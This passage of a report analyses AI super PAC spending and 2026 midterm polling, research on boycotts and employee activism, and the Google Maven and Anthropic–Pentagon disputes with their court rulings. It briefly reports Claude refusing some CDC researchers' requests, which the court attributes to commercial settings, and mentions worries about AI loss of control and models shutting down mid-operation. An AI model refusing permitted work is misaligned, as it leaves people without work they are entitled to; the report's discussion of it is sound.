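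Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries but only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. According to newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική* (2026) (in Greek), Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which opposes corporate influence, attributes this to AI's unpopularity, as do the observers whom Sledge quotes, and says that candidates "don't want" the network's support. The network instead says that money goes further in primaries because voters know less about the candidates. This is plausible, and would have been true in any year. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026) reports that Public First also largely stayed out of general elections. Public First held the popular position on AI, so public anger is unlikely to be the whole reason that both networks held back.

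Total spending is less certain than spending on Bores. Public First says it spent over $63 million on the midterms, and NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, for a total of at least $117 million. Stan, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White, gives only $79 million for all AI super PACs in House and Senate races. The larger total includes some spending outside those races, such as Leading the Future's $2 million on the Florida governor's race. Some of the remaining difference may be staff costs, issue advertisements, or transfers between groups. The $79 million figure is the better measure of the groups' spending to influence congressional elections.

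### What voters said about AI

*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 56% of voters in an NBC News exit poll said data centers mattered to their vote for Congress, with 23% calling them "crucial" and 33% a "major" factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters. ABC, CBS, CNN and NBC have traditionally shared a single exit poll, so the similar results should not count as independent confirmation. The Daily Caller News Foundation described the same 56% as voters who cared about "AI and data centers", which makes the result sound broader than concern about data centers.

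These voters rated each issue separately, so they could call any number of them important. Roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). When voters had to choose a single top concern, data centers did not appear in the reported results. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) gives CNN's results as 39% for the economy, 32% for democracy, 14% for immigration, 8% for health care, 4% for foreign policy and 3% for crime. These add up to 100%, so AI was probably not on the list. Cygnal's post-election poll did offer AI as an option, and it came last.

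The NBC poll also found that two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. According to CBS News, these voters tended to oppose a data center in their community, while those who expected AI to help were more open to one. The fight over data centers was therefore partly about AI itself, but the poll doesn't show whether voters' views of AI or of data centers came first.

### Did AI help the Democrats win?

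An ordinary backlash against the president could explain most of the results. Trump's approval rating was 38%, lower than at the 2018 midterms, and roughly six in ten voters said he was a factor in their vote for the House. CBS News' analysis of how Democrats won (2026) calls the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump" and emphasises frustration with the economy. Independents chose Democrats by 56% to 39%, according to the exit polls in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). Republicans would probably have lost many seats even if data centers had not been an issue.

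Some evidence suggests that data centers added to the losses. In the August survey described by Talking Points Memo, 48% of people who opposed local data centers planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Opponents were still more likely to support Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. However, the survey had only 1,000 respondents, and some may have turned against data centers because Democratic candidates they already liked were campaigning against the centers. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a local data center but still voted Republican.

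A September poll by the New York Times and Siena found that voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI, the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI policy drove voters to the Democrats. Data centers might still have done so, since people could trust Republicans on the technology while blaming them for electricity bills.

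Ohio is probably the strongest case for an effect. Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake had helped to defeat in 2024, returned to the Senate by beating the Republican Jon Husted 50% to 45%. Brown attacked Husted for supporting tax breaks for data center developers. The Republicans' own Senate campaign committee had warned that the issue was an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck", and it had no obvious reason to invent a weakness in its own candidate. Ohio was also unusually focused on the issue. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the local measures restricting data centers passed there, so the near-clean sweep on ballot measures reflects one state more than the national headlines suggest.

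Governor Greg Abbott of Texas reversed his position on data centers and still lost reelection. He had said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced in 2026 that the state would stop issuing new data center permits. The pause was incomplete until Public Citizen discovered that an automatic system was still issuing some permits, and the state shut it down. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said his pause existed "in name only", promised a moratorium on construction and won. Josh Shapiro made a similar reversal in Pennsylvania and was reelected. Party may be enough to explain the different results in 2026, since Shapiro is a Democrat and Abbott is a Republican.

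Even if data centers had decided every close race, legislative aides drafting a bill on AI safety testing would still have no example of a seat that changed hands because a candidate opposed such tests.

### Donors are not the public

Public First's $63 million came from people and companies with strong views about AI, some of which compete with OpenAI. Its spending, like Leading the Future's, shows how much its donors care rather than what voters want. Employees of AI companies also gave over $450,000 directly to Bores's campaign. He could reasonably welcome their support, but most voters in his district do not work for AI developers.

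Campaign spending can make public demand more visible by reminding people of views they rarely think about, but it can also make genuine demand look manufactured. Leading the Future attacked Bores for the support he received from rival super PACs, and Lasher treated the two sides as equally suspect. A legislator who cites voters' concerns about AI safety is more convincing if opponents can't reply that a developer paid to create those concerns.

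Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money after these results. But donors who want regulation have also begun to punish opponents. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded in June to counter the industry, spent over $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, who lost. A member who changes position now might be responding to voters, the threat of similar spending, or both.

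### What the winners have promised

Most newly elected members take office in January, so there are more statements than actions to judge. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, one of Public First's main beneficiaries, promised to regulate chatbots and demand "transparency, accountability, and technical standards" for generative AI. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the House's progressive caucus, wants the Democratic majority to make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked that technology executives would need to plant new forests for all the subpoenas he and his colleagues would print. Such subpoenas would require companies to hand over information.

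Some candidates backed by Leading the Future now sound much like its opponents. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" to ensure that AI develops "carefully and transparently". Byron Donalds, for whom the group spent over $2 million, won the governorship of Florida and endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, stayed closer to the group's position by stressing "American innovation and competitiveness".

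McAdams and Foushee could both keep their promises by voting for a law that only requires companies to publish documents. Neither promise mentions independent audits or a ban on releasing dangerous models, the provisions that drafters in California and New York had to give up. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and intends to spend again in 2028. It can succeed without passing any legislation if its allies weaken a bill in committee or help block it in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes.

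## Studies of companies under protest and of the employees inside them

People outside a company can stop buying its products, protest at its gates or give reporters reasons to criticise it, but they can't vote out its leaders as they can a legislator who ignores them. Sociologists and management researchers were studying how companies respond to such pressure long before anyone protested against AI. They found that these campaigns work through bad publicity and by changing who wins arguments among the company's managers and staff, and rarely by reducing sales.

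### Boycotts, protests and share prices

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined boycotts that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies in the sample, 53 conceded to the boycotters' demands, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got heavy media coverage, and this effect was larger for companies whose reputations had recently fallen.

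That success rate of 37% is probably too high for boycotts in general, because newspapers ignore most small ones. The rate also depends on the sample. When King later studied 133 boycotts from the same years, about 25% won a concession, according to the Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). The coverage also may not have caused the concessions. Reporters may prefer boycotts with an obvious villain and a reasonable demand, which a company would find hard to refuse even without coverage.

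In King's later study, a target's share price fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement of a boycott and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage. A 0.7% fall takes $7 billion off the value of a $1 trillion company. Shareholders bear that loss, and it affects the company mainly when it raises money or pays staff in shares. King (2011) also found that continuing coverage increased the losses. Boycotts of the most admired companies got 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of companies too obscure to be ranked, so he advised admired companies to concede early.

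Brayden King and Sarah Soule had already found a similar pattern for protests in *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007). They studied 342 protests against public companies that the New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990, and compared each company's share price with what its past relationship to the market would predict. Shares did about 1% worse than expected over 26 days, a period that began 20 days before the protest because investors often hear of one in advance. The average shortfall was only 0.4% when they left out cases where other company news, such as a merger or a lawsuit, broke in the same period.

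Share performance depended on the subject of the protest. Other things being equal, shares did about 4 percentage points worse after protests about labour and 5.5 points worse after protests about consumer issues. Each extra paragraph of New York Times coverage was associated with a further fall of 0.1 points. The number of marchers made no detectable difference, although the Belgian politicians Wouters and Walgrave studied had responded more to bigger marches. King and Soule think investors worry most about complaints from the people a company needs to operate. Investors might therefore ignore a march about AI catastrophe but react if a developer's engineers or paying customers were marching.

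Boycotts can also reduce a company's political support, which an AI developer needs when it lobbies against a safety bill. Corporations and Health's *Blacklisted Businesses* summarises research by McDonnell and a colleague, who found that after a boycott, politicians returned a larger share of the company's campaign contributions, Congress invited it to testify less often, and it won fewer government contracts.

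### Publicity instead of concessions

Companies can also respond to a boycott by publicizing their good deeds. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, counted press releases about good deeds, such as disaster relief or support for schools, before and after 221 cases in which a company faced a boycott. The average rose from 2.42 in the six months before the boycott was announced to 3.37 in the six months after. At similar companies that weren't boycotted, it fell from 2.61 to about 2.4, so a general trend can't explain the increase. Adjusted for how many other press releases each company issued, the number of these releases from boycotted companies rose by more than half relative to the comparison group.

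Companies announced more good deeds after a boycott than before it, but they did not give away more money in the later announcements than in earlier ones. None of the later releases mentioned the boycott. McDonnell and King argue that replying to an accusation draws attention to it, while an unrelated good deed dilutes it. The rate of these announcements rose by 12% for each additional newspaper article about the boycott, so the coverage that makes concessions more likely also produces more of this publicity.

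This looks like a symbolic response, similar to the easy promise in the earlier worked example, but McDonnell and King did not test whether companies issued press releases instead of conceding, and some may have done both. Symbolic responses can also have unintended effects. Research on 300 large US companies between 1993 and 2009 suggests that firms under repeated attack defended themselves by setting up board committees on social responsibility and publishing reports, and that these measures gave monitors more power and made the firms more receptive to later demands. Similarly, if an AI company creates a safety committee to quiet its critics, the committee's members may take the job seriously.

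### How German activists influenced drug companies

The most detailed account of public pressure changing arguments inside companies comes from West Germany. Its drug companies were early leaders in genetic engineering, but by the early 1990s some of the biggest had fallen behind. To find out why, Weber, Rao and Thomas (*From Streets to Suites*, 2009) followed six of the companies from 1980 to 1990, ending just before a federal law on the technology took effect. They read company documents and 295 newspaper articles and interviewed 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists.

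Environmentalists, feminists and religious conservatives in Germany all opposed genetic engineering. Activists compared the escape of altered bacteria to nuclear contamination and reminded Germans of Nazi eugenics. Several companies moved their investment out of Germany, even though the movement failed by most ordinary measures. Consumers kept buying genetically engineered drugs made abroad, the main shareholders rejected activists' resolutions, and labour leaders saw the activists as a threat to jobs. Executives fought the movement in public and scorned it in private.

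Weber and colleagues explain this by looking at how companies decided to build plants. An executive or scientist had to champion the project, and the rest of the board had to support it over rival uses of the money. Public hostility made championing biotechnology bad for a career. Executives who pushed it seemed to bring trouble on the company. Some scientists sent to work in an American laboratory did not want to continue the work when they came home. A former head of research recalled that some of his scientists hid their work from their children because teachers would criticise it.

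The hostility also helped people in the company who had other reasons to oppose biotechnology. Researchers trained in organic chemistry feared that molecular biologists would displace them, and heads of chemical divisions wanted the money for their own divisions. Both groups could now cite public concern about ethics and safety, whether or not they shared it.

Activists also lowered the investment's projected returns by causing delays. They filed objections, sued over procedure and distributed ready-made complaint forms to residents. In the state of Hesse, a Green environment minister blocked Hoechst's permits until a new government restored them. Hoechst waited four years or more for approval of its Frankfurt facility, while Boehringer Mannheim got approval to expand in Bavaria within a few months. One executive estimated that overspending a development budget by half cut a drug's total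 return by 10%, but launching a year late cut it by 30%.

How much this mattered depended on what else a company could invest in. Hoechst, Bayer and BASF also made chemicals, so their boards could compare a risky biotechnology plant with a chemical product that might pay off within two or three years. Specialist drug companies saw biotechnology as essential to their future and compared one biotechnology project with another.

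| Company | Main business | Local opposition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoechst | Chemicals and drugs | Strong | Decided in 1988 to make future biotechnology investments abroad |
| Bayer | Chemicals and drugs | Strong | Set up production in Berkeley, California, in 1988 |
| BASF | Chemicals and drugs | Moderate | Chose the Boston area for its main research centre |
| Schering | Drugs and some chemicals | Strong | Held back, then bought two US biotechnology firms in 1990 |
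| Boehringer Mannheim | Drugs | Weak | Expanded in Bavaria |
| Boehringer Ingelheim | Drugs | Weak | Largely kept to its existing sites |

The companies that moved abroad then struggled to coordinate research, production and marketing across distant subsidiaries. In the 1990s the specialists launched more biotechnology products than the diversified companies did.

Six companies are too few to separate the possible causes. The most diversified companies also faced some of the strongest local opposition, and the two specialists operated in conservative regions. Schering stayed in Berlin, a centre of the movement, but became bolder after new managers took over in 1989 and began selling its chemical businesses, which suggests that internal politics mattered as well as location. German companies might have opened laboratories in Boston and the San Francisco area even without protests at home,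 because much of the best biotechnology research was happening there.

Almost nobody in these companies agreed with the activists, who succeeded by weakening the technology's supporters and helping those supporters' rivals. The case suggests that public pressure may not strengthen the insiders who agree with it. At an AI company, a protest about a dangerous model might benefit lawyers worried about lawsuits, or a product team that wants the model's computing power. They may help a safety researcher win a delay but have no interest in the tests the delay was meant to allow.

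The case is also a warning, because the activists drove much of the work abroad without making it safer. They also chose their targets partly for convenience. One activist told Weber and colleagues that companies "probably sometimes got a harsher treatment than they deserved" because they were easier to protest against than university laboratories.

### Employees who organise

Employees took up the campaign for domestic-partner benefits, which extended health insurance to the partners of gay and lesbian staff. Many large US companies adopted these benefits in the 1990s and early 2000s, when they were still contentious. Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford studied their spread through the Fortune 500 in *The Nixon-in-China Effect* (2008). The title refers to President Nixon, whose long record of anti-communism protected him from suspicion when he opened relations with China.

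Briscoe and Safford found that domestic partner benefits spread to other companies when companies known for resisting activists adopted them, but mostly did not when the adopters had a reputation for giving in. Executives could dismiss companies that gave in as soft, but a resistant company's decision suggested that the benefits made business sense. By the same logic, a new safety test at Anthropic, which advertises its caution, would do less to persuade other developers than the same test at Meta.

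Organised employees seem to have sped up adoption. Later research on Fortune 500 companies found that those with a group for gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender staff adopted the benefits faster, though such groups may also have formed where managers were already sympathetic. In *CEO Ideology as an Element of the Corporate Opportunity Structure for Social Activists* (2014), Briscoe, M. K. Chin and Donald Hambrick used chief executives' political donations to measure how liberal they were, and found that employees were more likely to form such groups under more liberal chief executives.

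Employees apparently judge how their boss will react before they organise. Silence at an AI company is therefore not evidence that staff agree with its safety decisions, and visible dissent may mean that employees there can object at relatively little risk to themselves. A chief executive who often talks about catastrophic risk may receive more petitions from staff than one who mocks the idea.

The employees in these studies asked for benefits that cost their companies little, helped with recruitment and went to the employees themselves. Most safety measures are more expensive. Delaying a model's release, for example, reduces revenue and mostly protects people outside the company.

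### What AI workers can bargain with

In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, reviewed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers, including the 2018 Google staff protest over military work. He attributed the campaigns' successes partly to a shared culture, which helped AI researchers agree on what they objected to and organise quickly. They also had unusual bargaining power, because employers wanted to hire more of them than were available.

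Researchers can also put pressure on institutions that don't employ them by refusing to collaborate. In April 2018, more than 50 AI researchers said they would stop working with KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. The researchers ended the boycott within days, after KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control. He also said KAIST had never intended to build them. If that was true, the boycott won a clear public commitment but may not have changed the laboratory's work.

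Both of Belfield's conditions can weaken. Universities train more researchers each year, and a company that can automate part of their work needs fewer of them. The shared culture may also break down as companies grow and hire people who care less about the subject or who join because they want AI to advance as fast as possible.

Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan examine workers' authority as well as their scarcity in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*. They divide the handling of a possible harm into three steps: someone identifies it, someone decides whether it counts as a problem, and the company responds. Workers claim a say in these decisions on different grounds. Some are subject to the system, as when software sets a warehouse worker's pace. Engineers may claim control over what their labour produces, and people who work closely with a system may claim to know its faults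 best.

Safety researchers usually rely on the last of these grounds, which is strong for identifying a harm but weak for deciding what to do about it. Executives can accept a test result as accurate and still decide the risk is worth taking.

Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 shows that scarce skills may give one person little protection. Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, had refused to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove her name from it without an explanation. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Google later changed some of its procedures for reviewing research, but it did not bring her back, and in February 2021 it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader. Google could manage without two researchers. It would have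 struggled to replace everyone who signed the letter, but signing it did not amount to threatening to leave.

Staff anger may have had more effect in 2026, when Greg Brockman dropped his planned donation to Leading the Future, but that decision did not require OpenAI to change its products or schedule.

### Speaking publicly or working quietly

Safety researchers disagree about whether insiders should state their fears in public. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, thinks far more people should. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that sounding embarrassed by a worry teaches listeners to dismiss it, and that people who state the worry plainly often find that their listeners already share it.

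This argument is especially strong for employees of AI companies. Legislators and reporters assume that people who build a technology would say so if they thought it might kill everyone. If hundreds of employees privately believe this but publicly talk about "responsible development", outsiders will reasonably conclude that the danger is small. The public then demands less, and insiders who ask for tests have less public support.

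The case for discretion rests on the safety work that only insiders can do. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, imagines a developer that mostly ignores the risk of losing control of its AI but employs about ten people who take it seriously. He thinks they could still reduce the danger considerably by building safeguards that require few resources. They would need access to the models, some computing power and colleagues willing to tolerate them, all of which an employee could lose by publicly denouncing the company.

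Research on ordinary workplaces supports part of this worry. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), Ethan Burris found that managers rated employees who challenged existing practices as worse performers than employees who spoke up in support of those practices, and were less likely to back the challengers' ideas. These employees had spoken to their own managers. Going to the press would presumably hurt their standing more, though Burris did not study that.

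The research on boycotts supports speaking out, since companies conceded more often when media coverage was heavy. But the boycott campaigners had no position in the company to lose. The example of the German scientists also shows that public criticism can make insiders avoid a subject altogether, including insiders who might have helped make it safer.

Neither side can point to a fair count of successes. Public statements leave a record whether they work or fail, but quiet successes leave almost no record because researchers who persuade an executive rarely publish the fact. Employees who claim quiet influence may be right, but their salaries and shares give them a reason to believe it. The disagreement is largely about how much influence they have. The more often executives follow a researcher's advice, the more influence that researcher gives up by going public.

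California's experience in 2024 suggests that timing also matters. The June letter on whistleblowers reached legislators while they could still change SB 1047, but the September statement came too late for that. Employees who want to keep their jobs are safer signing as a group, because a company can dismiss one critic more easily than a whole research team.

### From retailers to AI developers

A consumer boycott is probably the weakest way to influence a frontier developer. Danye Wang, an accounting professor at the University of Iowa, tracked store visits and card payments at more than 500 companies from 2018 to 2020. She found that consumers rarely succeed in changing companies and that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power (Tippie College of Business, *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave with more*). Yakov Bart, a marketing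 professor, says boycotts of companies with a lot of market power are often less likely to succeed (Mello-Klein, 2023, *Do boycotts against McDonald’s and Starbucks work?*).

Someone angry with OpenAI can switch to a rival's chatbot in a few minutes, though businesses that have built their own software around a model will find it harder to leave. The best substitutes come from other companies racing to build the same kind of system. Switching therefore makes sense for a customer who objects to one developer's conduct, but it does nothing for one who objects to the race, unless one developer accepts stricter limits than the others.

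Publicity may also be less effective than it was when King collected his data. According to Northwestern University, his more recent view is that a targeted company might do better to "wait it out", because so many companies now face campaigns from left and right. AI developers appear in the news every day for many reasons, and King and Soule found that share prices fell less after a protest when a company had already received heavy coverage, perhaps because investors already knew the worst about it.

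Large investors could in principle pressure AI developers in ways that consumers can't. Microsoft has put billions of dollars into OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have done the same with Anthropic. A developer that constantly needs money for computing power has to listen to them. But these investors want to profit from better models and also sell AI products of their own, so they will probably worry about a scandal that threatens sales or brings regulators, and much less about a skipped test that nobody has heard of. If a safety measure would delay a release, they may well side with the executives who resist it.

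Campaigners' main advantage at an AI developer, compared with a retailer, is that its staff are scarce. In King and Soule's study, investors reacted most strongly to trouble involving workers and customers, and a frontier developer depends on a small number of researchers whom competitors would hire immediately. The threat of leaving is limited, however, because a safety researcher who moves to a rival may leave the first company less careful than before. The people who train the models have most of the bargaining power, so a safety team has to persuade them that a particular commitment is worth risking their jobs for.

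## Limits on military use at Google and Anthropic, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, several Google employees resigned over the company's work for the US military, many more signed a letter against it, and Google gave up the contract. In 2026, Google staff protested against another military agreement, but the company signed it. That year, Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for two purposes, and the government tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and defence contractors.

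### Project Maven

Google partnered with the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage to help choose targets. According to Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, employees objected in an open letter, but Google's leaders at first refused to give way. Several employees then resigned, opposition grew, and the company decided not to renew the contract. Nolan refers to hundreds of signatures in one place and thousands in another, so the size of the protest is unclear from her account.

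The protest probably caused the decision. Google's leaders were still defending the contract after the letter appeared, which suggests they had no plan to drop it. Google also had fairly little to lose by conceding. Nolan calls the contract lucrative, but Google did not depend on military work, and she reports no attempt by the government to punish it for leaving.

After the protest, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. This went further than dropping Maven because it also covered future contracts. But software that analyses footage is not obviously a weapon, so Google could have argued that the pledge permitted another project like Maven. In practice, according to Nolan, the protest made the company wary of defence projects in general.

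### How the pledge ended

Google removed the weapons pledge from its website in February 2025, more than six years after making it. The pledge was voluntary, so the company was free to drop it.

Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, says staff had also lost much of their influence. She blames layoffs, cost-cutting and executives' belief that AI may replace some engineers. She says technology workers had never organised well because companies used to treat them so generously that they had little reason to. If she is right, the bargaining power that Belfield described has already weakened.

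She also says that Google learned from Maven to restrict internal communication, and that it closed many staff mailing lists and its internal social network. She had resigned over Maven, so she presumably saw most of this from outside, and Google may have had other reasons for the closures. But in 2026 a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Fortune that many colleagues did not know about the new military agreement and that some had never heard of the letter against it. The 2018 protest may therefore have made the next one harder to organise.

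### What Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the relationship broke down and treats nearly all of these facts as undisputed.

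Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave its ordinary customers. By January 2026, these terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. The limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

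In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

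Both sides also argued in public. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed them with the New York Times in February. Unnamed people familiar with the talks also spoke to reporters. The private emails were much more polite, but Michael and Amodei both worried in them about the "noise" this coverage was creating.

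Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Although that label would imply that Claude was too dangerous to use, Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide it without the limits.

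Two days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. Michael did not write the memo justifying the designation until 2 March, and Hegseth made the designation formal the next day under two laws.

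Refusing the Pentagon's terms could cost a company far more than the contract was worth. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with a federal agency. Anthropic estimated that full enforcement would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It made that estimate for a lawsuit and had reason to choose a high figure, but even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement.

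### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's main argument concerns who should decide how the military fights. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said this authority belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Unlike Amodei, a president can be voted out of office. If every supplier could choose which lawful operations to support, a commander might discover in the middle of a war that some of them objected.

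The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company's power to withhold or alter critical technology endangers operations even if the company does not intend sabotage. Michael made a similar argument on CNBC in November, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that most of the department's supply chain consists of weapons developers, so a model they could not use for weapons was a risk to all of them. He said Anthropic's terms also forbade battlefield management, which made the restrictions he described much broader than the two limits in Lin's order.

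The Pentagon also cited three incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An Anthropic executive reportedly questioned Claude's use in a military operation. And Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would need to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond either limit. An officer planning an urgent operation could reasonably find that requirement unacceptable.

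Lin found innocent explanations for much of this. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The phone calls were part of an offer to allow exceptions, which would have given the military more freedom than a flat ban.

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. This suggests the limits would not hinder its work, but the Pentagon can still object to a company setting them at all. Anthropic can reply that the law does not reliably forbid mass surveillance. Legal experts told Nolan that the government may lawfully buy Americans' data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to the surveillance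 Anthropic wanted to prevent. Congress could change that law, and the Pentagon has a fair point that such decisions should be made by elected legislators rather than a contractor.

The argument justifies buying from someone else, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but it less clearly justifies ordering contractors to stop unrelated business with Anthropic. The government also did not consistently treat Anthropic as dangerous. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. According to Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

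### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In March, Lin suspended the measures before her while the case continued. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against judges interfering in military purchasing during a war. The two courts then reached opposite final rulings within a month.

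| | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Law | A 2010 law on sensitive military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may commit sabotage | "Any person", even one with no hostile motive |
| Reason for the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
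| Skipped procedures | A violation of Anthropic's rights | A harmless error |

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's view that Anthropic had acted without a bad motive. The court held that the 2018 law did not require a bad motive and that Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable.

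Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). By then, the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivering it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model. This reasoning could apply to any AI supplier, since all developers train their models and none can fully predict their behavior. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

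The courts also disagreed about whether the government punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly, which matters to anyone thinking of taking an internal dispute public. Lin concluded that it did. The D.C. Circuit majority found no connection between the government's action and Anthropic's public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

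Lin argues partly from the timing of the punishment, which came the day after Amodei's statement. This is weak evidence because Hegseth had set the deadline two days before the statement. Trump posted 73 minutes before the deadline, and a private refusal might have brought a penalty the same afternoon. Michael's memo is better evidence. He wrote that Anthropic had become a greater risk partly because it was using the negotiations for its own public relations and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record from before the dispute became public.

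The refusal probably triggered the designation, and the publicity probably made the punishment harsher. A customer who only dislikes a contract term has little reason to demand that other companies stop doing business with the supplier.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. The petition was still pending on 20 November. For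 now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own contracts, while Lin's injunction still blocks the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

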